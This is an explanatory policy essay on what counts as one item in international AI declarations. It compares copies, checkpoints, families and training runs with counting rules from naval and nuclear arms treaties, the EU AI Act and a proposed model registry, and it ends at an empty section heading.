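# What to count in international AI declarations when models can be copied freely

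## Declarations, models and copies: the background

In international security, a declaration is a statement by one state to others of what it holds or does. Some declarations are made under an agreement and others are voluntary. States have exchanged them for decades about troops, tanks and laboratories, and researchers and diplomats now ask what a declaration about artificial intelligence (AI) would contain. The answer depends on the unit, meaning what counts as one item on the list. The unit is fairly easy to choose for an army, since most people can agree on what one tank is. It is harder to choose for AI because a developer may store one model in hundreds of places, adapt it into dozens of versions and run it in many thousands of sessions at once, and any copy, version or session could count as "one AI".

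### What declarations are for

Diplomats class declarations as confidence-building measures (CBMs), steps that lower the risk of one state misreading another's intentions, usually without setting a binding limit. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, notify each other of them and let others observe them, all on a voluntary basis.

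The most familiar purpose of a declaration is reassurance. A government that knows only that a rival is building data centres has reason to assume the worst, and a declaration gives it information to weigh against that assumption. *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that as military capability moves into software, policymakers may find it harder to judge who is stronger, which raises the risk of miscalculation. The study also allows that AI used for intelligence work could make military power easier to see.

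Declarations can also provide warning. Where states routinely announce large exercises, an unannounced one stands out. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) makes the same point about departures from shared expectations in general. Their record as warnings is mixed. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing data on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. This was a signal, but it came after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

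A third use of declarations is to prepare for binding limits. The UN Secretary-General's disarmament agenda of 2018, which Puscas quotes, describes transparency measures as a possible "baseline for the pursuit of legally binding measures". Negotiators who want a ceiling need to agree on what they are counting and know roughly what the current numbers are. The 1999 version of the Vienna Document, for example, went beyond transparency and limited how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state could hold within three calendar years. Not every government wants to move from transparency to binding limits. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Puscas found, some states insisted that CBMs must not replace a binding treaty, while others treated them as a goal in themselves.

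Declarations can also be incomplete or wrong for ordinary reasons. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention use a set of forms to report laboratories, defence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Puscas describes the submissions as scant and inconsistent, partly because members lack trained staff but more because they lack willingness. Some states may report no major change while their biotechnology industry advances, and others submit wrong information because they ran out of time or two agencies failed to coordinate. These innocent errors can create the suspicion that the forms are meant to remove.

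### What AI proposals have asked states to disclose

Much of the early work on CBMs for AI concerned conduct and communication. CNAS discussed codes of conduct, military-to-military talks, openness about testing, and markings to show how autonomous a vehicle is. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, listed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, watermarks on AI-generated content, joint testing exercises, shared datasets and evaluations, and "system cards" (documents that describe a system's uses, limits and test results). Puscas gave governments a longer list of options, from publishing national AI strategies to setting up a UN expert group, but none of them involves a state counting its models.

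In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks reads both as confidence-building measures because they impose no restraints and include no means of verification. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since described the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and alerting each other to serious incidents.

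Proposals that anticipate limits on AI come closer to an inventory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China first notify each other of major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds, and only later negotiate a ban on training above a strict threshold. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief on the most capable general-purpose models, describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the computing power then checks that the notice exists before granting access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would have organisations declare much more, in confidence: model weights, training and usage data, and training code. *The Closing Window* (2026)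 calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, but from developers to their own governments. Another proposal would have states disclose how many large models they have.

These schemes cover training runs, deployments, weights and chips. A state that complied with all of them would keep several inventories, whose totals would have little to do with each other. Following a single model from its beginning helps show why.

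### From one training run to thousands of sessions

A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, a very long list of numbers set during training. Engineers call these numbers parameters when describing a model's size. During training, chips pass text and other data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. This work is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. The *base model* is the model that the large initial training run produces, before anyone adapts it.

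Long training runs can crash, so the developer saves the weights at intervals. Each saved version is a *checkpoint*. A checkpoint from late in the run may be almost as capable as the finished model, and nothing in either file shows which one is the finished product. A *weight file* is any stored copy of a model's weights, even if it is split into several files on disk.

Few developers offer the base model to the public unaltered. Most first train it further, usually with far less compute than the original run, to make it follow instructions, refuse certain requests or do well in a field such as law. This further training is called *fine-tuning*. The ChatGPT models of 2023, for example, were fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A fine-tuned model is one kind of *derivative*, which is any model made by altering, combining or learning from existing models. Derivatives also include models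 made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one without copying its weights. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*, so people unknown to the original developer can make derivatives of it in countries the developer has never dealt with.

A model has to run to be of use. A *deployment* is a service, product or internal use through which someone makes a model available, such as a chat application or a coding tool inside a ministry. Each deployment uses one or more *replicas*. A replica is one copy of the weights loaded on a set of chips, and it can serve many users at once. Each session or agent that a replica is serving at a given moment is a *running instance*, and these start and stop by the minute. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools.

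A hypothetical developer has done one large training run and kept 100 checkpoints as well as the finished base model. It has also made 20 fine-tuned versions of the base model, and it stores each of these 121 sets of weights in three places. Five products use the models, which run on 400 replicas in total, and at noon each replica is serving 50 sessions. The developer could truthfully say it has 1 AI (counting base models), 20 (fine-tuned derivatives), 363 (weight files), 5 (deployments) or 20,000 (running instances). The number of running instances may halve by midnight without any change in what the developer can do.

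The ambiguity already affects measures in use. For brevity, Shoker and colleagues used "foundation model" for both base and fine-tuned models. They also noted that system cards often describe the base model while the public gets a fine-tuned one, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce the published results. They thought this was especially awkward between adversaries, because a state may have reasons to overstate or understate its base model's abilities.

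### The first copy and the next

The cost of making a model bears almost no relation to the cost of making another one exactly like it. Some round assumptions make the gap concrete. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 FLOP, and suppose each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations per second. That is about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and some loss of this kind is normal when thousands of chips have to work together. Suppose also that a chip rents for $2 an hour. Then:

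- 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5×10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

On 20,000 chips the run would last nearly five months. The cost estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, so the full cost of the first copy is higher. Newer chips that ran twice as fast for the same rent would cut the computing bill to $70 million.

A trained model can be copied in minutes. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 1.05 trillion parameters and takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4×10^12 bits, if each parameter occupies one byte. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second transfers it in 14 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer takes 28 minutes. Either way, the copy works as well as the original and fits on a few drives of the kind that any electronics shop sells.

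A state can copy a weight file for almost nothing, but fine-tuning or running the model costs more. A fine-tuning run that used a thousandth of the original compute would cost about $140,000 on the same assumptions. If each chip holds 80 gigabytes, as a standard H100 does, the weights alone fill 14 chips, and a replica on 16 chips costs $32 an hour for as long as it is loaded. The number of chips a state has therefore limits how many replicas it can run.

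Much of the technical writing on verification starts from this difference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board favours monitoring computing power because it is detectable, excludable (a supplier can withhold it) and quantifiable, whereas data and algorithms "are easily copied and shared". Trained weights, like data, are easy to copy. An outside observer has some chance of noticing a months-long training run on thousands of chips, but very little chance of noticing a 14-minute transfer. Shoker and colleagues similarly explain that efforts to detect misuse emphasise hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. They doubt, however, that hardware controls are enough, given fine-tuning and the supply of open-source alternatives.

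### Four tests for a unit

A candidate unit passes the boundary test if two parties can agree where one item ends and the next begins. Other fields offer mixed evidence on how much this matters. Participants in a workshop that Puscas reports pointed out that states developed CBMs for outer space without ever defining a space weapon. CNAS, however, attributes the weakness of norms in cyberspace to the lack of agreement on basic definitions and to some countries' wish to escape limits. These observations are compatible because the need for a definition depends on what the measure has to do. A hotline works without one because the callers can explain what they mean. But declared numbers can be compared only if both sides have counted the same thing, so a declaration that is to serve as a baseline for limits needs an agreed boundary early.

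The completeness test is whether an outsider can check that the list is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives verification two tasks, establishing that declarations are correct and establishing that they are complete. Completeness is harder to establish for anything that copies easily. An inspector can examine a declared item, but to show that no undeclared item exists, the inspector needs some trace that every item must leave, such as a building, a power bill or a shipment of chips. Without such a trace, outsiders can only trust the state that its declaration is complete.

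Another test is cost, meaning whether adding an item takes money or time. If it does, the figure in a declaration will still be roughly right some months later, and a sudden rise will be a useful warning because somebody must have decided to spend that money or time. If adding an item is free, the total can rise a hundredfold because an engineer changed the backup schedule. Deleting files is also free, so a state could report a dramatic reduction while keeping everything that mattered.

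The last of the four tests, capability, is whether the number tracks what the state could do with its AI. A missile count is a rough measure of destructive power. With AI the link is looser because, as CNAS puts it, AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the computer or the combustion engine than a discrete one like missiles. Ten small models that sort post may matter less than one that can break into foreign networks. The parties cannot simply attach a capability score to each item, either. Shoker and colleagues note that developers often discover what a model can do only through further testing after training, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current methods of examining a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. A unit could therefore pass the other three tests and still fail this one, leaving states with an accurate count that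 told them little about the threat they faced.

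## Counting rules in earlier arms agreements

Arms negotiators also couldn't directly count what their governments feared, such as losing a battle at sea or suffering a surprise attack. Warheads can be counted in principle, but they are hidden inside other objects. The parties to the main treaties therefore agreed to count substitutes, using *counting rules*, conventions that fix how many units a given object counts as. Some of these rules differed greatly from the physical facts. Under the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, a bomber able to carry 20 nuclear weapons counted as one warhead.

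### Tons and silos

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, by total weight. The official text in the British foreign ministry's archive, FCDO (1924), allowed 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire and 175,000 tons each to France and Italy. Japan got 315,000 tons, and no replacement battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018). If every ship were that size, the United States and the British Empire could have 15 each, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each. Tonnage was a reasonable substitute for fighting power because big guns and thick armour are heavy, but it did not measure how well crews could shoot.

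The treaty also had to define which ships counted as capital ships. Its definitions, in a copy from the National Library of New Zealand, included any new warship with a "standard" displacement above 10,000 tons or a gun larger than 8 inches. Standard displacement was itself a convention that excluded the ship's fuel. Navies responded to these limits by building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and the powers had to negotiate again over smaller warships in London in 1930.

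Half a century later the United States and the Soviet Union counted launchers: the silos that hold land-based missiles and the tubes that hold missiles on submarines. Their Interim Agreement of May 1972, from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze strategic missile numbers at 1972 levels for five years, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Article I, quoted in Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Either side could add submarine launchers by giving up older launchers, up to a total of 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

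Launchers were a convenient unit to count because a silo takes months to dig and a satellite can photograph the work, whereas a spare missile can be stored in a shed. But SALT I left out bombers and put no limit on warheads, just as the United States was fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. The number of warheads could therefore multiply while the number of launchers stayed the same.

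### The type rule

SALT II, which Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, limited MIRVs without counting warheads. The full text (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1979) allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Of these, at most 1,320 could be bombers with long-range cruise missiles or launchers for MIRVed missiles, and at most 820 could be launchers for MIRVed ICBMs.

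These lower ceilings worked only if each side could tell a silo with a MIRVed missile from a silo without one. Satellites cannot see under a missile's nose cone, but each side could watch the other's test flights. The negotiators therefore classified missiles by type. If a party had ever flown a type with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, regardless of what it carried and even if the type had also flown with a single warhead. Launchers followed the same principle. Under this *type rule*, every item of a type counts as if it were the most capable item of that type that its owner has tested.

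At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like silos for multiple-warhead (MIRVed) ones, so the parties deliberately overcounted by agreeing to count every ICBM launcher in both areas as MIRVed.

A party that wanted an exemption had to make the difference visible. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers, and it promised to give them "functionally related observable differences" within six months of the treaty's entry into force. These were features that the other side's satellites could see and that showed the aircraft could not do a bomber's job, so a cosmetic change such as new paint would not have qualified.

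Because so much depended on types, the parties had reason to contest how a type was defined. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones in its number of stages or kind of propellant, or by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can lift).

The two sides still disagreed about this definition. The United States never ratified SALT II, although both governments said they would comply with it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. President Reagan abandoned it in 1986. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists among his reasons the Soviet deployment of a second new type of missile, the SS-25, which Moscow called a permitted update of an older one. This dispute arose even though both sides could estimate the missile's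 dimensions fairly well, and a family of AI models has no length or diameter to measure.

### From attributed warheads to real ones

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) came closer to counting what both sides feared. It attributed the same fixed number of warheads to every deployed missile of a given type. The final limits were 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 attributed warheads, of which ballistic missiles could account for 4,900. A missile and its launcher counted as one unit, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty*. A separate limit held the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 metric tons.

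The number of warheads attributed to a missile was partly negotiated. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three. It promised in SALT II to keep to three, and START I attributed three to each Minuteman III.

For new types the negotiators wrote a rule against deliberate under-testing. Without one, a party could fly a large missile with two warheads, declare two, and add more in a crisis. In the text from Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organisation, a new type counts as the largest number of warheads with which it has flown. Unless the missile's front section is of a fundamentally new design, the number also has a floor. To find it, the parties take 40% of the missile's throw-weight, divide by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, and round down. For an invented missile that can lift 4,000 kg and whose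 lightest warhead weighs 300 kg:

- 40% of 4,000 kg = 1,600 kg
- 1,600 ÷ 300 ≈ 5.3, which gives a floor of 5

This missile would count as five warheads even if its owner had only ever tested it with two.

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, dropped attribution for missiles and counted the warheads actually in place. The treaty text, NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers. Inspectors could visit bases to check the declared figures. The treaty still counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried. START I had counted most American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads each.

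The American B-52 can carry 20 cruise missiles, which is also the most that SALT II allowed on any existing type of bomber. Suppose a party had 60 such bombers and 1,490 warheads on its missiles:

- Treaty count: 1,490 + 60 = 1,550, exactly at the limit
- With every bomber fully loaded: 1,490 + (60 × 20) = 2,690

The real number could be 74% higher than the declared one without any violation. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* cited the bomber rule in arguing that the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. One reason for the rule was that neither side kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so a count of loaded weapons would have been near zero. Another was that bombers take hours to reach their targets, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack.

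New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported. Verification inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the caps. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

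Putin later offered to keep to the limits for a year after expiry if Washington did the same. The Kremlin responded to reports of a possible informal deal by saying that any extension would have to be formal, according to KSAT's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (2026). Six months after the expiry, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue, according to the newspaper's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that negotiations should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

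After 2023 each side could still photograph the other's silos and airfields, but it had no inspectors to check how many warheads a missile carried. Launchers and bombers were a cruder unit than warheads, but they were easier to check without the other side's cooperation.

### Why the substitutes held

The substitutes worked, to the extent that they did, because the objects were expensive, slow to build, visible and tied to particular places. A missile submarine costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, in one of a few shipyards that the other side already watches.

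New START relied on these properties at almost every step. A missile began to count when it left the factory, and a silo when workers first installed and closed its door. Deployed ICBM launchers had to stay at ICBM bases, and a spare missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit between facilities. The parties gave items unique identifiers, kept a database and notified each other of changes. An item left the count only through agreed procedures for destroying or converting it. To cheat, a party would have needed hidden factories, bases and crews.

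In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain much of this history by two properties of a technology. The first is *distinguishability*, or how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, the other side needs closer inspection to detect cheating. The second is *integration*, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a highly integrated technology gives away more unrelated secrets.

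Long-range missiles show how the first property can change. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on them. Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets flew from large, well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets.

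Warships combined high integration with high distinguishability. Inspecting a shipyard to check one battleship's weight could have exposed many other secrets. The 1922 treaty had no inspections, and it could do without them because heavy guns and armour made a battleship easy to tell from a merchant ship, even from a distance.

The worst combination is low distinguishability with high integration, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They place cyber weapons there, along with modern drones, motor vehicles, recent biotechnology and satellites since 1970. The only arms control agreement in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

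They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike and states will not want to let others inspect systems that so much else depends on. They suggest governments might do better to regulate behaviour, whose effects others can observe, than to limit capabilities.

Their evidence fits the theory well, though they coded the cases themselves. They rate 23 of 29 historical cases as strong support, and they set political factors aside by assumption. A declaration of AI models might avoid part of the problem. If states listed all their large models, civilian and military, nobody would need to tell the two kinds apart. The integration problem would remain, because inspections could still expose commercial and military secrets. These two properties also don't capture the difficulty of copying. A drone may be hard to classify as military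 or civilian, but each new one has to be built in a factory, while an AI model can be copied freely.

### Originals, copies and cyber weapons

Statisticians have long measured things that anyone can copy. The System of National Accounts, the international standard behind figures such as gross domestic product, treats software as the result of two stages, in which a producer first makes an original and then copies it. The original is an asset whose value depends on the income its owner expects from it. If statisticians cannot estimate that income, they use what the original cost to make. A copy can also count as an asset if a business acquires it for long-term use, normally more than a year. The 2025 revision recognises data as a produced asset and identifies AI separately as a kind of software.

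The accounts can handle copying because they measure spending rather than the number of files. If a company makes a thousand copies of its own program on its own servers, it spends almost nothing, so recorded investment hardly changes. A declaration could likewise count costly originals and ignore cheap copies. But statisticians depend on sales records, company accounts and reasonably honest survey replies, and they rarely collect data from a respondent that is preparing for war with them. A stolen copy also works as well as a paid-for one but produces no invoice.

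Vaynman and Volpe found that states had considered limits on cyber weapons but had not agreed on any by 2020. A treaty that limited the size of stockpiles would be hard to apply even to a single item. A cyber weapon is often code that exploits a flaw in someone else's software, and a security consultant may use the same code to test a client's network. Two programs that exploit the same flaw could count as one weapon or two. CNAS blamed weak norms in cyberspace on the lack of agreed definitions. Without those definitions, each state would answer these questions in whatever way suited it.

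The total would also be a poor measure of power. A software company can make a cyber weapon useless overnight by fixing the flaw it exploits, so a stockpile of 100 items could lose much of its value in a month with no change in the count. Copies can spread without lowering the original owner's total. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack code that most analysts trace to the US National Security Agency. Within weeks other people had built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and demanded payment.

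Counting the warheads on a missile tells an inspector something about the missile but leaves it intact, whereas an inspector who sees a cyber weapon clearly enough to identify it may be able to copy it or warn the company whose software it attacks. The cyber weapon's owner therefore has a strong reason to refuse inspection even when it has declared the right number. States have had more success in agreeing on conduct. In a 2015 UN report, for example, government experts recommended that states not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

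### Rules that survive free copying

Some treaty rules did not depend on objects being scarce. The type rule rates a kind of object by the most its owner has shown it can do, so the rating is the same for one copy or a million. The START I floor, which stopped a party from gaining by testing a missile below its potential, could also be useful for AI models. Negotiators would need a substitute for throw-weight, and they would still have to agree on where one type ends and another begins.

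Rules about when an item starts to count can still work for AI models if the parties tie them to an event. Under New START, a missile started to count when it left the factory. For an AI model, the equivalent could be the end of a long training run, because the run takes time and money even if later copies do not. The same event could trigger the duty to notify the other side.

The rules about quantity and location in earlier arms agreements are much less effective for AI models. Declaring a base is a poor way to keep track of something that fits on a few drives. A serial number identifies one missile, but a copied file has the same identifying marks as the original. A limit on copies would therefore be far harder to check than a limit on buildings or chips.

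Rules for eliminating weapons are the hardest to apply to models that can be copied freely. To remove B-52s from the count under START I, the United States cut them into pieces and left the wreckage in the open for Russian satellites to photograph, so Russia could be confident that those aircraft would never fly again. An inspector who watches an engineer delete a weight file learns only that one copy is gone, and other copies may remain.

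## Counting base models

One way to count original models and ignore copies is to count the large training runs that produce base models. The count then stays the same however many copies of a model its developer stores.

### Why start with the training run

Under the rounded assumptions used earlier, a training run of 2×10^26 FLOP costs about $280 million in chip rental and occupies 20,000 chips for more than nine months. A run that large is expensive and hard to hide, so the base model as a unit does fairly well on the cost and completeness tests.

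Deleting every copy of a model's weights does not undo the training run that produced them, so a run stays in the count, unlike a missile that has been destroyed. The total number of runs can therefore never fall, unless the parties count each year's runs separately.

A drawback of ignoring copies is that a state could steal another country's best model, or download an open-weight one, and truthfully declare zero because it had done no training run. The count shows who has made large models, which is some guide to who could make the next one, but it does not show who has them.

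The parties would also have to decide when to count unfinished runs. A developer that stops at 80% of the planned compute still has a usable checkpoint. If only finished runs counted, developers could avoid declaring a model by stopping just before the end, so it makes more sense to count a run once it passes an agreed amount of compute.

### The registry proposal of 2024

Besides a threshold for which runs matter, the parties need a rule for when a model becomes a new one. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) offers rules for both. It proposes national registries, in which developers would report their most capable models to their own government before public release. Governments would fine developers that failed to register, and business customers would have to check that the models they used were registered. Registration would not be a licence, and it would not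 require a model to meet any safety standard.

Under the example values they gave, a model enters the registry if it meets any one of four conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- The training data came to at least 10^14 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
- The model uses at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning parameters that take part in processing any one token.
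- The developer used at least 10^23 FLOP and trained the model mainly on data from a high-risk field, or someone has shown that the model makes dangerous work in such a field easier. The fields are nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, biology, cyberattacks, and the ability of an AI to copy or improve itself.

McKernon and colleagues chose these values to leave out every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. Both compute figures also appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

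The first three conditions overlap but are not equivalent. By a common approximation, training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10^14 tokens therefore needs about 6×10^25 FLOP, and it would enter the registry only because of the amount of data.

To decide what counts as new, the proposal groups similar models into *families*. GPT-3, for example, was already eight models when OpenAI published it, with sizes spanning three orders of magnitude, and by 2024 at least fifty models could go by that name. A full report on each would have created too much paperwork for both the developer and the registry. The proposal borrows this approach from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company register a medicine once if its versions differ only in dose strength.

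A family's first version gets a complete entry, including its size, training compute, data, security measures and test results. A later version needs a complete entry if it exceeds the best earlier version by 20% in size, total training compute or amount of data. The proposal would also require one when a score on a test of dangerous capabilities rises by 20%, or when a model passes a set mark, such as 80% on a test of self-replication. It acknowledges that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist. For any smaller change, the developer reports only the new version's name.

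A model deployed more than two years after its family's first registration must also start a new family, because better algorithms could by then make a model of the same size and compute far more capable. (One passage instead suggests that a version needs a complete entry after three years, but that rule could never apply if a new family is due after two.) Developers would check and update their entries twice a year.

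With no other rule, every developer would put all its models into one family to save paperwork. McKernon and colleagues therefore proposed that all members of a family have the same security requirements and open-source status. If one member became capable enough to need tighter security, the tighter requirements would apply to every member. A developer with a small, harmless model would then have a reason to register it separately.

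### Families and the type rule

This last provision closely resembles the type rule in SALT II, since a weak model in the proposed registry would be subject to the same obligations as the strongest model related to it. In both cases, outsiders do not have to examine each item, and any ambiguity counts against the owner.

The resemblance is weaker in how the parties learn what the strongest item can do. Each superpower could watch the other's missile tests, but a developer tests its models in-house and can choose not to run a test whose result it would have to report. The 20% rule avoids this problem by relying mostly on size, compute and data, much as SALT II defined a new missile by a 5% change in its dimensions or weight. Those quantities are easier to record than capability, but they are only proxies for it.

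Incentives would also change if states counted families in their declarations. Classifying a missile as MIRVed under SALT II used up part of a ceiling, and placing a model in a strong family in the registry brings extra duties. But a plain count of families doesn't penalize large ones, so a state that wanted a low number would put all its models into a single family. The parties could prevent this only by attaching further consequences to membership in a family, such as a rating based on the family's best test result or limits on how its owner may use or store all its members.

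### One model for life in the EU

The European Union has had to answer the same question in law. Its AI Act regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

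The Commission acknowledges that distillation, merging and similar techniques make it hard to say where one model ends, so it reads "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. The law firm Orrick writes in its summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), that such work produces "never a new model". But another company can become the provider of a new model by modifying an existing one heavily enough.

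This rule is simpler than the registry's because it has no 20% trigger or two-year limit. It suits a regulator, which wants the provider to keep assessing risks for as long as the model is in use. In a declaration between states, it could hide a great deal of development, since a developer could keep extending an old model for years and still report only one model. The boundary also depends on the meaning of "foundational", because a developer that starts another long run from its existing weights could describe that run as either new pre-training or further development of the old model.

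The EU uses two training-compute thresholds to classify models. As a rough guide, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. On the earlier cost assumptions, training runs at these thresholds would cost about $140,000 and $14 million in computing. In late 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at tens of millions of euros.

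Both levels leave room for judgment. The Commission does not consider a model that only plays chess or transcribes speech to be general-purpose, even after 10^24 FLOP of training. A provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can argue that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below that level if it is equally capable or has an equivalent impact. States would need to be especially careful with narrow models, since a rival might worry more about a system built to design pathogens than about a chatbot. The registry's lower threshold for high-risk fields handles narrow models better.

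The EU's notification rule is the closest existing precedent for a declaration of training runs. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan and reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large run starts. In the notice, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it reached it.

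The public learns much less. Providers send their notices through a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so. It gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes new complaint tools and a list of more than 180 signatories to a code on labelling AI content, but does not mention a list of systemic-risk models.

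Such a list would probably be short. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### One developer, four totals

A hypothetical developer trains a base model with 2×10^26 FLOP. It then trains the model further and saves three checkpoints, at cumulative totals of 2.1, 2.2 and 2.75×10^26 FLOP, so the third took 25% more compute than the second. It also distils a small model, using only an additional 10^24 FLOP.

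The developer keeps the base model and the first checkpoint to itself. It sells the second checkpoint under one name, the third under two names (one for businesses and one for consumers) and the small model under one name. All the sales begin within two years.

| What counts as one | Items | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A training run above 10^26 FLOP | The base model's run | 1 |
| A complete entry under the 20% rule | The second and third checkpoints | 2 |
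| A product name | One for the second checkpoint, two for the third, one for the small model | 4 |
| A distinct set of weights | The base model, three checkpoints and the small model | 5 |

The further training adds a total of 0.75×10^26 FLOP, which is too little to count as another run above the threshold. The second checkpoint needs a complete entry because it is the first version on sale, and the third needs one because it exceeds the second by more than 20%. The small model only needs to be listed by name as part of the family. The count is probably also one under the EU's lifecycle rule, although a distilled model with a large pre-training run of its own would be harder to classify.

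The developer can change some of these totals with very little effort. A third name for the same product raises the count of names to five, and saving another checkpoint raises the count of weights to six. The count of complete entries can even fall when the developer sells more versions. If it also sells a version at 2.46×10^26 FLOP, before the third checkpoint, that version exceeds the second checkpoint by about 12%, and the third checkpoint exceeds the new version by about 12%. Neither increase reaches 20%, so the total drops from two complete entries to one.

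McKernon and colleagues compare each version with the best one before it, so four successive steps of 19% would double a family's training compute (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0) without triggering a complete entry. Negotiators could prevent this by measuring from the last complete entry instead. The two-year limit helps, but a developer can release four versions in much less time.

The count of training runs is the hardest of the four to manipulate but also the least informative. It stayed at one even though the developer continued past the base model with nearly 40% more training.

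### Gains that need no new run

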